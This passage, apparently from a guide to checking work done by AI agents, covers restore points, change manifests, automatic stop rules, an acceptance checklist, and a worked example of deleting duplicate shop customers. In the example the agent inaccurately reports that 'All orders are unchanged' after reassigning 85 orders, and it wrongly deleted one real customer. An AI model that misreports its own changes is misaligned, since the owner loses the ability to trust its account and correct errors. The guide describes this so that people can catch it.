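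His remedies have to be in place before the agent starts. They include a journal that logs each operation before applying it, data stored with its old versions, logs that programs can only add to, and read-only backups. Without them, he warns, there may be nothing left to reverse. Even with them, restoring a database doesn't undo what other systems have already done with the bad data, such as placing trades.

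Banning agents from all repairs would be too strict. They can write a recovery script faster than most people, and the truthful notes in the tests by Pakhomov and colleagues clearly helped. But even when given the correct value, the models got a third of the targets wrong. A reasonable compromise is to treat the repair as a new task. The agent proposes it, the plan becomes an entry, and a person compares that entry with the system's records before anything runs.

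### A manifest that people will read

People may not read a long manifest. Docker says developers turn off Claude Code's approval prompts because they would otherwise have to approve every command that lists a folder or displays a file. They will give a table of 800 correct changes no more attention than they give those prompts.

If an agent renames 798 photos and deletes two, an alphabetical list hides the deletions among the renames. The manifest should list deletions first, then counts that don't match, then failed steps, and collapse everything else into a summary that the reader can expand.

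Some entries should stop the agent whether or not anyone is reading:

- a deletion that reaches outside the folder or table the task concerns
- a change to a production system that the user didn't ask for
- a permanent deletion with no restore point
- a mismatch after a copy, if the next step deletes the originals

A program can apply these rules without understanding the task. The list needs to stay short, because people will learn to click "continue" automatically if a rule stops twenty harmless jobs a week. Somebody also needs to receive the alerts. When an agent works overnight, it is usually better for it to wait until morning than to guess.

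### Accepting a finished task

The following procedure is for anyone deciding whether to accept an agent's work. It should take a few minutes for a small task.

1. Copy the agent's final message and mark each claim about a change or about what can be restored.
2. Get the list of changes from the system. If there's no manifest, use Git, a row count or a directory listing.
3. Read the deletions, mismatched counts and failed steps.
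4. Match the two lists in both directions. Look for claims with no change behind them and for changes that the agent didn't mention.
5. Open a few of the changed objects and read their contents. Include something the agent deleted, using the restore point.
6. If the result is a program, run it the way its users will.
7. Note when the restore point expires, then accept the work or return it with the correct values.

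Step 2 is the one to keep if there's time for nothing else, because the remaining comparisons depend on it.

### A record for 60 duplicate customers

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to delete 60 duplicate customers from her live database. She pauses sales from 10:00 to 10:30. The restore point for every line is `shop-1000`, a snapshot of all tables that the platform takes at 10:00 and that lasts seven days. At 10:04 she restores it to a separate copy to check that it works.

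| Line | Time | Object | Operation | Before | After | Exit code | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10:06 | Customers | Delete 60 (planned) | 4,200 rows | 4,140 expected | none yet | Trial run on the copy |
| 2 | 10:06 | Orders | Delete 85 (planned) | 5,310 rows | 5,225 expected | none yet | Trial run on the copy |
| 3 | 10:15 | 85 orders | Alter customer number (done) | Duplicates' numbers | Remaining customers' numbers | 0 | Comparison by order number |
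| 4 | 10:16 | Customers | Delete 60 (done) | 4,200 rows | 4,140 rows | 0 | Comparison by customer number |
| 5 | 10:16 | Orders | None | 5,310 rows | 5,310 rows | not applicable | Row count |

The agent had planned only line 1. It didn't know that deleting a customer from this database also deletes their orders, which the trial run revealed in line 2. A program held the request because nobody had asked to delete any orders. The owner told the agent to transfer the 85 orders to the remaining customers first, which it did in line 3.

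At the end, the agent reports, "I removed 60 duplicate customers. All orders are unchanged." The second sentence is false because 85 orders now belong to a different customer record, although the number of orders is the same. The row count in line 5 would have supported the agent's claim, and only the comparison in line 3 contradicts it.

The owner then looks up ten of the deleted customers in the copy. Nine are duplicates, but the tenth is a man with the same name and address as his father, which no count could have shown. She copies his row back into the live database. The details behind line 3 include the old customer number of each order, so she can also return his two orders to him. Restoring the whole snapshot would have brought back the 59 other customers and, if done after 10:30, erased new sales. Since one of the ten deletions was wrong, she decides to check the other 50 before the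 snapshot expires.
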